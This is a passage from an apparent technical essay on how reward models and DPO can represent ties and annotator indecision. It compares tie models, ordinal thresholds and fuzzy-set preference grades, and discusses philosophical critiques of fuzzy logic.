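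If annotators often declare ties across the whole dataset, four ties in ten is fewer than two equally good responses would get, and the model fits a larger difference in quality to account for the shortfall. The reward gap between A and B now depends on how annotators judged unrelated pairs, so fitting Davidson's model is no longer equivalent to dropping the ties.

One shared tie parameter may not be enough. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both models to votes from Chatbot Arena and found errors above 10% on ties. They then let the tie parameter vary between pairs of chatbots, building it from a few numbers per chatbot to limit overfitting. This reduced the errors on ties by two orders of magnitude. Chatbots are compared with each other thousands of times, but a pair of responses usually gets only a handful of votes,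 so a reward model would have to predict the tie parameter from the text.

### What a tied pair does in training

The training penalty for a tied pair is −ln P(tie). Its slope with respect to the reward gap shows how strongly training on the pair pulls the two rewards together. In Rao and Kupper's model the slope is P(A better) − P(B better), and in Davidson's it is half of that. Counting the tie as half a vote for each response in the Bradley-Terry model also gives half the difference, but with Bradley-Terry probabilities.

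For a tied pair, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is zero when the rewards are equal and grows as the gap widens, whether the loss uses Rao-Kupper, Davidson or a half vote for each response. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores A above B by 2, and responses with equal rewards tie half the time. The slope is then 0.67 for Rao-Kupper, 0.38 for a half vote and 0.23 for Davidson. The formula therefore changes how strongly a tie pulls the rewards together, but a tie model otherwise has much the same effect on tied pairs as a half vote.

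The models also differ in how they treat pairs with a winner. In Rao and Kupper's model, the loss for a win is −ln σ(gap − ln θ), so the gap must be larger than in the Bradley-Terry model to reach the same loss. This is the same form as the loss Meta used for Llama 2's reward models, with the margin fixed at ln θ. Meta chose its margins by hand, but a tie model can estimate the threshold from how often annotators declare a tie.

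### Experiments with manufactured ties

Most of the experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model, plus a constant that cancels within each pair. Any formula for wins and ties can use these implied rewards.

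Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested both tie models in this way in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one as nominal winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 for French to English. For summarization, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated each prompt's pair with the smallest implied reward gap as tied. These tied pairs made up 15.3% of the data. They set the tie parameters so that equal responses tie half the time, rather than estimating them.

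Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as wins for the nominal winner lowered task performance. Using either tie model prevented this drop, and the trained models reached about the same performance while staying closer to the original model. The published version, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2025), also reports improvements over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

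The table shows how often each model's implied rewards led to the correct label on held-out pairs, at the lowest of three values of τ. The first two rows use Rao and Kupper's rule to turn rewards into labels.

| Training | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, with tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
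| Rao-Kupper, with tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| Davidson, with tied pairs | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

The model trained without ties was overconfident on tied pairs. It gave most of them a preference probability close to 0 or 1, and its reward gaps on them had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper model. Developers who discard close pairs to get cleaner training data can expect similar overconfidence.

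Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, derived much the same Rao-Kupper loss and trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 pairs, of which up to 30% were ties. They counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score. In their example, two answers about the choreographer Ninette de Valois both scored 8.5, but a popular dataset records one as better. Their method predicted preferences better than DPO on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

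In both studies, a tie means that two automatic scores were equal or nearly equal, not that a person was undecided. The experiments are good evidence that tie models handle small differences well, but they do not test the case where an annotator finds one answer more accurate and the other kinder.

*When Labelers Stay Silent* (ICML 2026) lets labelers decline to choose when the difference is too small for them to discern, then sorts the tied pairs into "both good" and "both bad". It reports that small models allowed to declare ties gave better supervision than large models or human experts forced to choose. If this holds up widely, much of the money spent on expert labelers is spent on getting them to state preferences they do not have.

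Separating ties between good answers from ties between bad ones also matters because Bradley-Terry training uses only the gap between two rewards, so two excellent answers have the same effect as two terrible ones. Someone who wants the language model to produce more excellent answers and fewer terrible ones needs a label for the level of quality, and that label shouldn't also cover answers the annotator couldn't judge. A developer who read the "Both bad / cannot judge" label from *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* as "both bad" would penalise some good answers for being hard to check.

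### Forced answers and hidden ties

Most existing preference data has no ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns when annotators would have declared ties according to Rao and Kupper's model but had to pick one response. They assume that an annotator who sees a tie picks either response with equal probability. Under that assumption, the learned reward gap is always too small, by at most ln[(1 + θ²) / (2θ)].

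For the ten annotators, if the true gap is 0.49 and θ is 2.45, forced answers lead to a gap of 0.41. This equals the half-vote figure because random picks count as half votes on average. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose solving for the true gap during training and using it to correct the loss.

The bias depends entirely on the coin-flipping assumption. Rao and Kupper's model suggests instead that an annotator below the threshold still has a faint impression of which response is better. If annotators follow that impression when forced to choose, A's share of the forced votes is σ(0.49), or 62%, and a Bradley-Terry model trained on those votes recovers the gap of 0.49 without bias.

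The kidney study allows a rough comparison of the two assumptions. Each rule can be fitted to the pooled votes of the group with the coin, then used to predict the votes of the group without it.

| Rule | Predicted share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Undecided people pick at random | 77.3% |
| Undecided people follow a faint impression (Rao-Kupper) | 81.4% |
| Davidson, or dropping the undecided | 88.7% |
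| Observed when people had to choose | 83.4% |

The faint-impression rule comes closest, but pooling different questions is crude, and the rule can be far off on a single question. On the question where 35 of 62 people chose the coin, it predicts that 71% of the forced group would choose it, but 90% did. There is decent reason to doubt that forced answers within ties are random, though not much reason to trust any one replacement for that assumption.

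Liu, Ge and Zhu tested their method without human tie labels. Correcting the loss with θ = 5 raised the accuracy of a very small model from 53% to 60% on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons according to one judge model and 54% according to another. They also asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the responses in each of more than 160,000 pairs were equally good. Llama 3 found 847 ties and Qwen2 found 3,553. Both judged the same responses, so the fourfold difference comes from the labelers, and a threshold estimated from one labeler's ties may not suit another labeler.

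A developer also cannot recover the number of ties from forced answers alone. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that anonymous two-way votes identify the overall lean on a question but not what share of the feedback was neither a yes nor a no. Letting people abstain identifies that share directly.

Asking annotators about ties is far more informative than inferring them afterwards. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each recorded preference is correct, flipped or really a tie. This protects training: when its developers added ties to 30% of the training data, its lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. But it was weak at detecting individual ties. Its estimated probability of a tie averaged 0.094 on the added ties and 0.084 on the clean pairs, and a randomly chosen added tie would have a higher estimate than a randomly chosen clean pair only 62% of the time.

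Annotators' answers are also noisy. In *EmoPrefer*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three trained annotators compare descriptions of people's emotions in videos. The annotators agreed 69.3% of the time when ties were left out and 59.2% when they were included. Some of that drop occurs because people agree by chance less often with three options than with two.

### Ties as the middle of a scale

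On many forms, annotators grade how much better one response is, and a tie is the middle grade. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, shows that Rao and Kupper's model is the three-answer case of a more general model. The annotator again perceives a noisy gap between the responses, and thresholds divide the range of possible gaps into grades. Seven grades require six thresholds, but only three need to be estimated if the scale is symmetric.

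Agresti applied this to the typewriter ribbons, which 30 secretaries had compared on a seven-grade scale. A single set of thresholds for all ten pairs of ribbons fitted well, with a misfit statistic of 49.8 when about 53 would be expected by chance. The test assumes that the answers are independent, although the same secretaries judged every pair. Still, the result shows that shared thresholds can work when the options are similar products that differ mainly in quality.

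Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, applied the same model to reward modelling and learned the thresholds together with the rewards. They trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, whose grades run from −3 to 3. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained with older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at best 16.1% and 48.7%.

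Benchmark results were more mixed. With a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, the symmetric version averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, against 80.2% for a model with Llama 2's margins, but on RM-Bench it scored 65.1% and the margin model 65.7%. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model ranks a pair wrongly, the mean reward gap is 0.5, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Part of this difference may come from scale, because their training penalises large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small. The raw gaps of the two models are therefore hard to compare.

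The middle grade needs more scrutiny because it can mean different things. Afsharrad and colleagues define it as covering both annotators who find the responses about equal and those who are unsure which is better. In HelpSteer3, the zeros are averages of opposed preferences, so a learned threshold measures how often annotators disagreed mildly. Benchmark accuracy will not reveal this problem. When the researchers moved every label by one grade, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%.

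Liu, Pan and colleagues object to thresholds. They argue that Rao and Kupper's model needs a tie parameter that someone must tune, that it extends poorly to more grades, and that a reward model has no need to predict ties. They instead give each grade a soft label and suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. Finer grades helped in their simulations, where the Llama-based model scored 76.7% on RewardBench with two grades, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five.

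The first two objections have mostly been answered, since Agresti's model covers any number of grades and Afsharrad and colleagues learn the thresholds from data. The third is partly right, because training a language model requires only the rewards. But if a model predicts how often people will choose a tie, a developer can check the prediction and learn from its errors, whereas a soft label of 0.5 makes no such prediction.

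### What people mean by a draw

Chatbot arenas have collected more ties from human judges than any other source, and their rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the two chatbots are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three datasets with about 160,000 comparisons, of which 30% to 40% were draws. They ran four rating systems with and without updating the ratings after a draw, and predicted each result before seeing it.

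Ignoring the draws improved accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random did not help. Draws were barely related to how close the two ratings were. In the tenth of comparisons with the widest rating gaps, draws were only 4% to 11% less likely than elsewhere. GPT-4.1 labelled 3,000 questions for difficulty and objectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

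Tang and colleagues conclude that draws reflect the question more than the chatbots. That is a problem for a rating system with one score per chatbot, but less of one for a reward model, which scores individual responses. When two chatbots of very different strength both answer an easy factual question correctly, their responses are about equally good. Draws were less common on the most subjective questions, where criteria should conflict most often. That fits the view that most arena draws mark small differences between responses, although people may simply have stronger tastes in creative writing.

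### Where a single score runs out

The small-improvement test from the previous section produces a pattern that no threshold can fit. Suppose an annotator prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but cannot decide between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. Let u be the annotator's score for each response and δ the threshold.

1. The two preferences require u(A+) − u(A) > δ and u(B+) − u(B) > δ. Added together, the differences exceed 2δ.
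2. The two ties require u(A+) − u(B) ≤ δ and u(B+) − u(A) ≤ δ. Added together, the differences are at most 2δ.
3. Both sums equal u(A+) + u(B+) − u(A) − u(B), which cannot be more than 2δ and at most 2δ.

Luce's theory explains why someone might judge each neighbouring pair in a long row of cups equal, but it cannot explain an annotator who is undecided on both sides of this test. When answers are noisy, the contradiction shows up as a poor fit, even with only three responses. In the invented example below, 100 people make each comparison, and the last column shows the best fit of Rao and Kupper's model with one shared threshold.

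| Comparison | Observed: first, tie, second | Best fit: first, tie, second |
|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 90, 10, 0 | 64, 35, 1 |
| A+ against B | 10, 80, 10 | 31, 66, 3 |
| A against B | 10, 80, 10 | 3, 66, 31 |

A single score fits best with B halfway between A and A+. The fitted gap between A+ and A is 2.8. With the same threshold, matching the 90 wins would require a gap of 4.4, but A+ and B would then tie only about 48% of the time. Davidson's model does no better; it predicts 62 wins for A+ over A and 66 ties with B.

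The compromise is worse on typical preference datasets, which contain many unlike pairs and few near-identical edits. If pairs like A and B dominate, the fitted gap between A+ and A shrinks towards zero, and the reward model assigns almost no extra reward to an improvement that nine in ten people can see.

Ordinary accuracy won't reveal this, because the model still ranks A+ above A. The overall tie rate won't reveal it either, because the errors on edits and on unlike pairs nearly cancel out. In the example, the model predicts ties in 56% of comparisons, and people judged 57% to be ties.

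A developer can find the problem by splitting the held-out pairs into edits of one response and pairs of unlike responses, then comparing predicted and observed tie rates at similar reward gaps. A shared threshold implies that the tie rate depends only on the gap. If unlike pairs tie much more often than edits at the same gap, the model is using one threshold for two kinds of tie. With 100 held-out answers per comparison, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the example's errors of 25 points on edits and 14 on unlike pairs would be easy to detect.

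A separate threshold for unlike pairs, similar to Ameli and colleagues' approach, would fix most of the tie rates but not the remaining votes. If A+ scores higher than A, the model has to predict that A+ beats B more often than A does, but in the example each beats B 10 times in 100. If held-out improvements like A+ leave the votes in comparisons with B unchanged, no tie model suits those pairs, and the developer needs a model that can record incomparability separately.

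Many datasets may pass this test. Closeness was the most common single explanation of hesitation in the kidney study, though far from the only one, and the typewriter ribbon data passed with one set of thresholds. Where indecision does mark small differences, a tie model is hard to improve on. It adds only one button to the form and one parameter to the loss, it still gives exact probabilities, and a few hundred held-out answers can show that it is wrong. With the form from the previous section, it is natural to start with annotators who answered "equally good" or said they saw no real difference, and to leave out those who lacked a fact or felt torn.

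## Modelling indecision as a fuzzy grade

The ordinal models at the end of the previous section put sharp thresholds between grades such as "slightly better" and "clearly better", although ordinary English has none. Fuzzy set theory, which the engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, is a mathematics for such vague words. Researchers have recently used it to train language models on human preferences.

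### Degrees of membership

A fuzzy set contains something to a degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains it or does not. A membership function gives that degree. Suppose a developer could measure how much better one response is than another, and call this difference the lead. The membership function for "clearly better" might be 0 for leads up to 1, then rise in a straight line to 1 at a lead of 3. A lead of 2 would then count as "clearly better" to degree 0.5.

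The 0.5 describes only how well the phrase fits a lead that everyone may know is exactly 2, so chance plays no part. An annotator can read both answers, check every claim and still hesitate between "slightly better" and "clearly better", because the meaning of the words does not settle the case. The best argument for fuzzy grades is that a probability is an odd way to describe this annotator, who has nothing left to find out. A probability works well when an annotator hesitates because they don't know whether answer B's claim is true, since learning the fact could end that hesitation.

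The distinction between degrees of truth and degrees of uncertainty was central to the debate that *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1994) provoked among fuzzy logic researchers. In one reply, Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets give the example of a man 1.75 metres tall, who may count as tall to degree 0.5 even though his height is known. They argue that degrees of uncertainty apply when a statement is either true or false but nobody knows which.

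Elkan doubted that fuzzy grades and probabilities are so distinct. The degree to which 1.80 metres counts as tall might just be the probability that people would label someone of that height as tall. A developer can easily apply this idea to annotation by counting the share of annotators who tick "clearly better" at each size of lead. But a model with thresholds and noise also predicts that this share rises smoothly, so the counts alone cannot show that "clearly better" needs a fuzzy set.

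### Fuzzy numbers and preference relations

A triangular fuzzy number (l, m, u) represents a phrase such as "about 0.7". Membership is 0 at l, rises in a straight line to 1 at m, and falls back to 0 at u:

membership of x = (x − l) / (m − l) from l to m, and (u − x) / (u − m) from m to u.

To average triangles, one averages the three parts separately. The average of (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.6, 0.7).

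A fuzzy preference relation is a table that gives, for each pair of options, the degree to which the first is preferable to the second. In the usual version, the degrees for A over B and B over A add up to 1, and 0.5 means indifference. Some variants leave more room for indecision. An incomplete relation leaves blank the pairs that someone could not compare. An intuitionistic relation has separate degrees for and against, and hesitation is 1 minus their sum. For the ten annotators, this gives 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for hesitation. Researchers developed most of these tools for committees and other groups. A recent example, *Group Decision-Making System with Sentiment Analysis of Discussion Chat* (2025), combines fuzzy consensus modelling with an analysis of the group's messages.

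Such a table also needs a rule that links its cells. Tetsuzo Tanino proposed two in 1984. Under the additive rule, the degree for A over C is the degree for A over B plus the degree for B over C, minus 0.5. Two degrees of 0.7 give 0.9, but two degrees of 0.8 give 1.1, which is not a valid degree. Under the multiplicative rule, the odds multiply, so two degrees of 0.7 give 0.84. This rule has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, in which reward gaps add and odds therefore multiply. A developer who fits Bradley-Terry rewards to fuzzy grades adopts the multiplicative rule, regardless of what the grades mean.

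### From labels to a training target

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, made the most direct attempt so far to train a language model on fuzzy preferences. They turn each annotator's label into a triangle:

| Label | Triangle |
|---|---|
| B is clearly better | (0.0, 0.1, 0.2) |
| B is slightly better | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Tie | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) |
| A is slightly better | (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) |
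| A is clearly better | (0.8, 0.9, 1.0) |

If annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 instead, a difference of one point counts as "slightly better" and a larger one as "clearly better". The method then has five steps:

1. For each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, it finds a consensus triangle. It starts from the median and repeatedly adjusts the annotators' weights, so that outliers count for little or nothing.
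2. It ranks the annotators by closeness to that consensus and averages their triangles, with weights that depend on rank.
3. It averages the criteria, giving more weight to those on which annotators agree more.
4. It defuzzifies the result, which means turning the fuzzy quantity into a single number. The number is the centroid, (l + m + u) / 3.
5. It uses the centroid as a soft label in DPO.

Suppose the ten annotators judge on one criterion, the decided ones all say "clearly better", the undecided ones say "tie", and everyone has equal weight. The average triangle is

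[4 × (0.8, 0.9, 1.0) + 4 × (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) + 2 × (0.0, 0.1, 0.2)] / 10 = (0.48, 0.58, 0.68),

and its centroid is 0.58. Counting the undecided as half votes gives 0.60. The small difference arises only because a clear win counts as 0.9 here instead of 1.

The method does not weight annotators equally. On the standard reading of the formula, with the published settings, annotators in the middle of the ranking by closeness to the consensus get the most weight. With four annotators, the middle two get 43% each, while the closest and the furthest get 7% each. Among the ten annotators, if the consensus is near 0.58, the undecided rank first, the four who chose A next and the two who chose B last. The A voters then get about 69% of the weight and the B voters 4%, which raises the target from 0.58 to about 0.75. This is surprising because Pan and colleagues designed the method partly to preserve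 minority views.

### The triangles cancel out

Under the published equations, the triangles cannot carry each annotator's uncertainty into training as intended. A short derivation shows this, although Pan and colleagues do not discuss it.

1. Every triangle in the label table has the form (m − 0.1, m, m + 0.1). The difference between two triangles is therefore the difference between their midpoints, repeated three times. The outlier weights and the ranking depend only on midpoints.
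2. The weights for the criteria depend on the centroids of the annotators' triangles, and the centroid of a symmetric triangle is its midpoint.
3. The averaging is linear. If M is the weighted sum of the midpoints and W the sum of the weights, the result is (M − 0.1W, M, M + 0.1W).
4. The centroid of that triangle is M.

The triangles' width does not affect the training target, which is exactly what a developer would get by replacing the five triangles with 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Lopsided triangles would not change much, because the centroid of a weighted average is the weighted average of the centroids. Each label would still act as a single number, its centroid, and its shape could otherwise matter only by changing the weights.

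Yet Pan and colleagues report that triangles beat midpoints. On MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair, accuracy was 0.900 with triangles and 0.855 with midpoints alone. The test had 200 pairs, so the difference is 9 pairs, or only about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. The difference must have another source, such as random variation between training runs, different settings, or code that departs from the equations. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would be an easy way to check whether random variation explains it.

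### What the results measure

The table shows the main results on MultiPref for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Accuracy is measured on 200 pairs on which annotators largely agreed, and the uncertainty score on 200 on which they disagreed. Separation is the chance that the model's prediction is closer to 0.5 for a random disputed pair than for a random agreed pair. SimPO and IPO are variants of DPO.

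| Model | Accuracy | Uncertainty score | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.726 |
| DPO on majority votes | 0.795 | 0.900 | 0.751 |
| IPO on majority votes | 0.840 | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| SimPO on majority votes | 0.895 | 0.597 | 0.746 |
| FGD-Align, midpoints only | 0.855 | 0.919 | 0.804 |
| FGD-Align | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.812 |

FGD-Align also had the highest accuracy on the other two datasets, 0.965 on HelpSteer2 and 0.900 on pairs that language models had labelled. SimPO came second on both, with 0.955 and 0.860.

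The uncertainty score is a poor measure of how well a model represents annotator indecision. It equals 1 minus the average distance between the predicted probability and 0.5, so a model that answers 0.5 to everything gets a perfect score. The worst possible score is 0.5, not 0 as Pan and colleagues state. The model before preference training scored 0.9199 and FGD-Align 0.9214, so training barely changed the score. The score also penalises a sensible prediction of 0.75 on a pair that annotators split three to one.

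Separation is more informative, because a constant prediction scores only 0.5. FGD-Align clearly improves on DPO on this measure, but the version with midpoints alone achieves nearly all of the improvement, which suggests that the benefit comes from replacing majority votes with soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also reports consistent gains over its baselines from soft labels, without fuzzy sets. It warns that higher preference accuracy does not guarantee better responses, and that DPO with the ordinary soft-label loss, the kind FGD-Align uses, suffers from this problem.

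The model's responses provide better evidence for the method. On prompts where annotators disagreed, the entropy of the trained model's answers, a measure of their variety, was 6.87, compared with 6.66 before training and 5.75 after ordinary DPO. The higher entropy could also be due to soft labels, since the comparison did not include the version with midpoints.

Elkan likewise questioned whether fuzzy logic deserved credit for the success of fuzzy controllers, the small programs that ran camcorder stabilisers and car transmissions. He thought they worked because they had few rules, did not chain conclusions together, and let engineers tune their numbers, and that other methods could have offered all three features. Hamid Berenji, who built controllers at NASA, replied that so few rules were enough because the sets were fuzzy. FGD-Align as published can't be defended this way, because its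 equations give the same target without the triangles.

### Awake and asleep

The best-known philosophical objection concerns how fuzzy logic calculates a compound statement's degree of truth from the degrees of its parts. Under Zadeh's rules, "P and Q" has the smaller of the two degrees, "P or Q" has the larger, and "not P" has 1 minus the degree of P.

In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson imagines someone drifting off to sleep. At some moment "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are both true to degree 0.5. "He is awake and he is asleep" then also gets 0.5, although it seems plainly false. Kit Fine made a similar point in "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975) with a blob on the border between pink and red, which is a borderline case of each colour but not a borderline case of being both.

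Changing the rule for "and" doesn't help. The Łukasiewicz rule adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. If "awake" and "asleep" each have degree 0.5, it gives 0 for "awake and asleep", which is right, but it also gives 0 for "awake and awake", which should get 0.5. Any rule that uses only the two degrees must give both statements the same result, because the inputs are the same. In "Vagueness by Degrees" (1997), Dorothy Edgington concludes that degrees of truth should combine as probabilities do, taking into account how one statement bears on the other.

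Defenders of fuzzy logic accept the odd result for borderline cases. Dubois, Prade and Smets consider it natural that a man of 1.75 metres is to some degree both tall and not tall. Experiments published in 2011 by David Ripley and, separately, by Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier give them some support, because many people accepted such sentences about borderline cases. But the same rule implies that if "A is clearly better than B" and "B is clearly better than A" are each true to degree 0.5, then so is their conjunction, which is harder to accept.

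A related objection in the 1994 debate is weaker. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel imagined a passenger on a crashed plane, with no news of whether he survived. They argued that fuzzy logic would make it half true that he is both dead and alive. But a careful user of fuzzy logic would not grade his survival, because it is unknown rather than vague. A developer who records a fuzzy grade of 0.5 because an annotator lacked a fact is also treating something unknown as vague.

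The objection would apply to a rule that joins grades with "and", such as "give a bonus if the response is clearly more accurate and clearly kinder". It doesn't apply to FGD-Align, which only averages grades.

### Does fuzzy logic collapse?

Elkan's own objection is a theorem, which he first published in the 1993 conference version of *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*. Take Zadeh's three rules and add a fourth, that logically equivalent statements have the same degree of truth. Classical logic treats these two as equivalent, since both express "if P, then Q":

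- not (P and not Q)
- Q, or (not P and not Q)

If P has degree 0 and Q has degree 0.5, "not (P and not Q)" has degree 1 − min(0, 0.5) = 1, but "Q or (not P and not Q)" has degree max(0.5, min(1, 0.5)) = 0.5. Elkan proves that if these formulas are always equivalent, any two statements must have either equal degrees or degrees that add up to 1. Since true statements have degree 1, every other statement must then have degree 0 or 1.

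Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that no serious author in the field had ever assumed the fourth rule in this form. The equivalence depends on the law that every statement is either true or false, which fuzzy logic drops by design. Trillas and Alsina (2001), in *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered*, showed that a fuzzy theory can keep the equivalence but then loses the De Morgan laws, which link "and" to "or" through negation. Bělohlávek and Klir (2007), in *On Elkan's theorems*, gave simpler proofs to clarify what the theorems mean.

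These replies seem logically correct. In practice, though, Elkan is right that a programmer who simplifies fuzzy rules may unknowingly use an equivalence that doesn't hold in fuzzy logic. He also acknowledged that the theorem does no harm in systems that don't chain inferences, and a method that only averages labels is such a system.

### Lindley's challenge

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave a different argument against fuzzy methods in "Scoring Rules and the Inevitability of Probability" (1982). He supposes that people assign numbers to uncertain statements and receive a penalty that depends on what turns out to be true. Under broad conditions, numbers that cannot be rescaled into probabilities receive a larger penalty than some alternative set of numbers in every possible case.

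For example, possibility theory, a branch of fuzzy set theory that deals with uncertainty, expresses complete ignorance by assigning 1 to both "A is better" and "B is better". If the penalty is the squared error, the total is 1 whichever response is better. Assigning 0.5 to each gives a lower total penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in both cases. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty*, Lindley (1987) went further and challenged his opponents to find any task that could not be done better with probability.

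Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers, in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, recast Lindley's argument as a game. They found that decomposable measures, a class that fuzzy logic uses, need not be ruled out when the penalties are added up. This narrows the dispute less than it might seem, because Lindley's result already permits numbers that can be rescaled into probabilities, and many decomposable measures can be rescaled this way.

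Two other replies question the assumptions of Lindley's argument. The first is that penalties require statements that turn out true or false, and "A is clearly better" may never do so. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, extends the argument to several non-classical logics, but in all of them a statement's truth value is 0 or 1. The second is that the argument assumes a person gives one exact number for each statement. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, calls the corresponding assumption about bets the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it compelling. Lindley's argument therefore proves little about someone who reports a range from 0.4 to 0.8.

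### Where the numbers come from

Even if a developer accepts all these replies, someone still has to decide that "clearly better" means 0.9, and there is no agreed way to check that decision. Walley found that Zadeh had modelled "likely" differently in two successive examples, without giving a reason for either choice. A probability of 0.8 counted as "likely" to degree 0.9 in one example and 0.5 in the other.

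Pan and colleagues give no evidence for the values in their label table. These values matter little for the ten annotators' answers, where raising "clearly better" to 0.95 and lowering its opposite to 0.05 moves the target only from 0.58 to 0.59. They matter much more when all the annotators answer "clearly better". The target is then 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 9, or 2.2. With 0.99 in the table, the gap would be 4.6. The table therefore limits how large a reward gap the model can learn, and that limit was not based on the annotators' answers.

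Defenders of fuzzy grades can rightly answer that probabilities for vague phrases are also hard to determine precisely, but it is clear what would make those probabilities wrong. If "slightly better" means that a fixed share of people would prefer the response, as in the ordinal-feedback study, other people's votes can show that an annotator's grades are too high. Elkan's proposal would make fuzzy grades testable too, by treating the degree as the share of people who would use the phrase. The degree would then be a probability about word use, leaving much less reason to keep a separate theory.

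Walley proposes translating each phrase into a probability bound instead of a membership function. "Probably" becomes a probability of at least 0.5, and "very probable" at least 0.75. He admits that the exact bounds are somewhat arbitrary and recommends basing them on studies of how people use the words, but one number per phrase is still much easier to justify than a whole function.

### What averaging and defuzzifying leave out

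Defuzzification discards the width of the triangle, which was the reason for using one. FGD-Align loses information even earlier, because averaging the votes gives the same triangle whether all the annotators were undecided or none were. Ten ties average to (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), as do five votes for "A is clearly better" and five for "B is clearly better".

Training eventually needs a single number, so the usual recommendation is to keep the quantity fuzzy for as long as possible and defuzzify last. This is reasonable if the width affects training before it is discarded. For example, the width could be used to reduce a pair's weight in the loss, so that the model learns less from comparisons that annotators found hard. Pan and colleagues describe the preference strength as an adaptive weight, but their published loss contains only the centroid. The label table would also have to change, because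 it gives a tie and a clear win the same width.

### Possibility as an upper probability

Fuzzy degrees can also be interpreted as limits on probabilities. A possibility distribution gives every state of the world a degree from 0 to 1, with at least one state at 1. The possibility of an event is the highest degree among the states in which it happens. The necessity of an event is 1 minus the possibility that it does not happen.

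In Dubois and Prade (1997), *Bayesian Conditioning in Possibility Theory*, possibilities are upper bounds on probabilities that nobody knows exactly. A distribution encodes minimum probabilities for a series of nested ranges. Suppose an annotator's remark that A is slightly better supports three judgements about A's lead in quality:

- It is between 0 and 1 with a probability of at least 0.5.
- It is between −1 and 2 with a probability of at least 0.8.
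- It is certainly between −2 and 3.

The matching distribution has degree 1 on the first range, 0.5 on the rest of the second, 0.2 on the rest of the third, and 0 elsewhere. The possibility that B is better is 0.5 and the possibility that A is better is 1, so the probability that A is better lies between 0.5 and 1.

Walley and de Cooman (2001), in *A behavioral model for linguistic uncertainty*, apply this reading to what people learn from vague statements such as "Mary is young". They concentrate on monotonic descriptions. "Clearly better" is monotonic because if it fits a lead of a given size, it fits every larger lead at least as well. An earlier conference paper from Ghent, *Describing linguistic information in a behavioural framework*, likewise concludes that possibility measures can in general model such statements. Reading the degrees as upper probabilities answers the complaint that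 they have no meaning, because an upper probability affects which bets a person should refuse.

A possibility measure must give at least one state degree 1, so when there are only two outcomes, at least one of them has an upper probability of 1. The measure can therefore set a lower bound above 0 or an upper bound below 1 on the probability that A is better, but not both. The ten annotators' answers put that probability between 0.4 and 0.8, which makes the upper probability 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so no possibility measure matches them exactly. The closest ones that cover the range give 0.4 to 1 or 0 to 0.8, and each includes probabilities that the answers rule out. Possibility measures cannot express an exact probability of 0.6 either.

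### Fuzzy numbers on the probability scale

A fuzzy number can express the range if it describes the probability itself, giving each probability p from 0 to 1 a degree of possibility π(p). Walley shows how to convert such a number into lower and upper probabilities. If π reaches 1 at m, the lower probability is m minus the area under π to the left of m, and the upper probability is m plus the area to the right.

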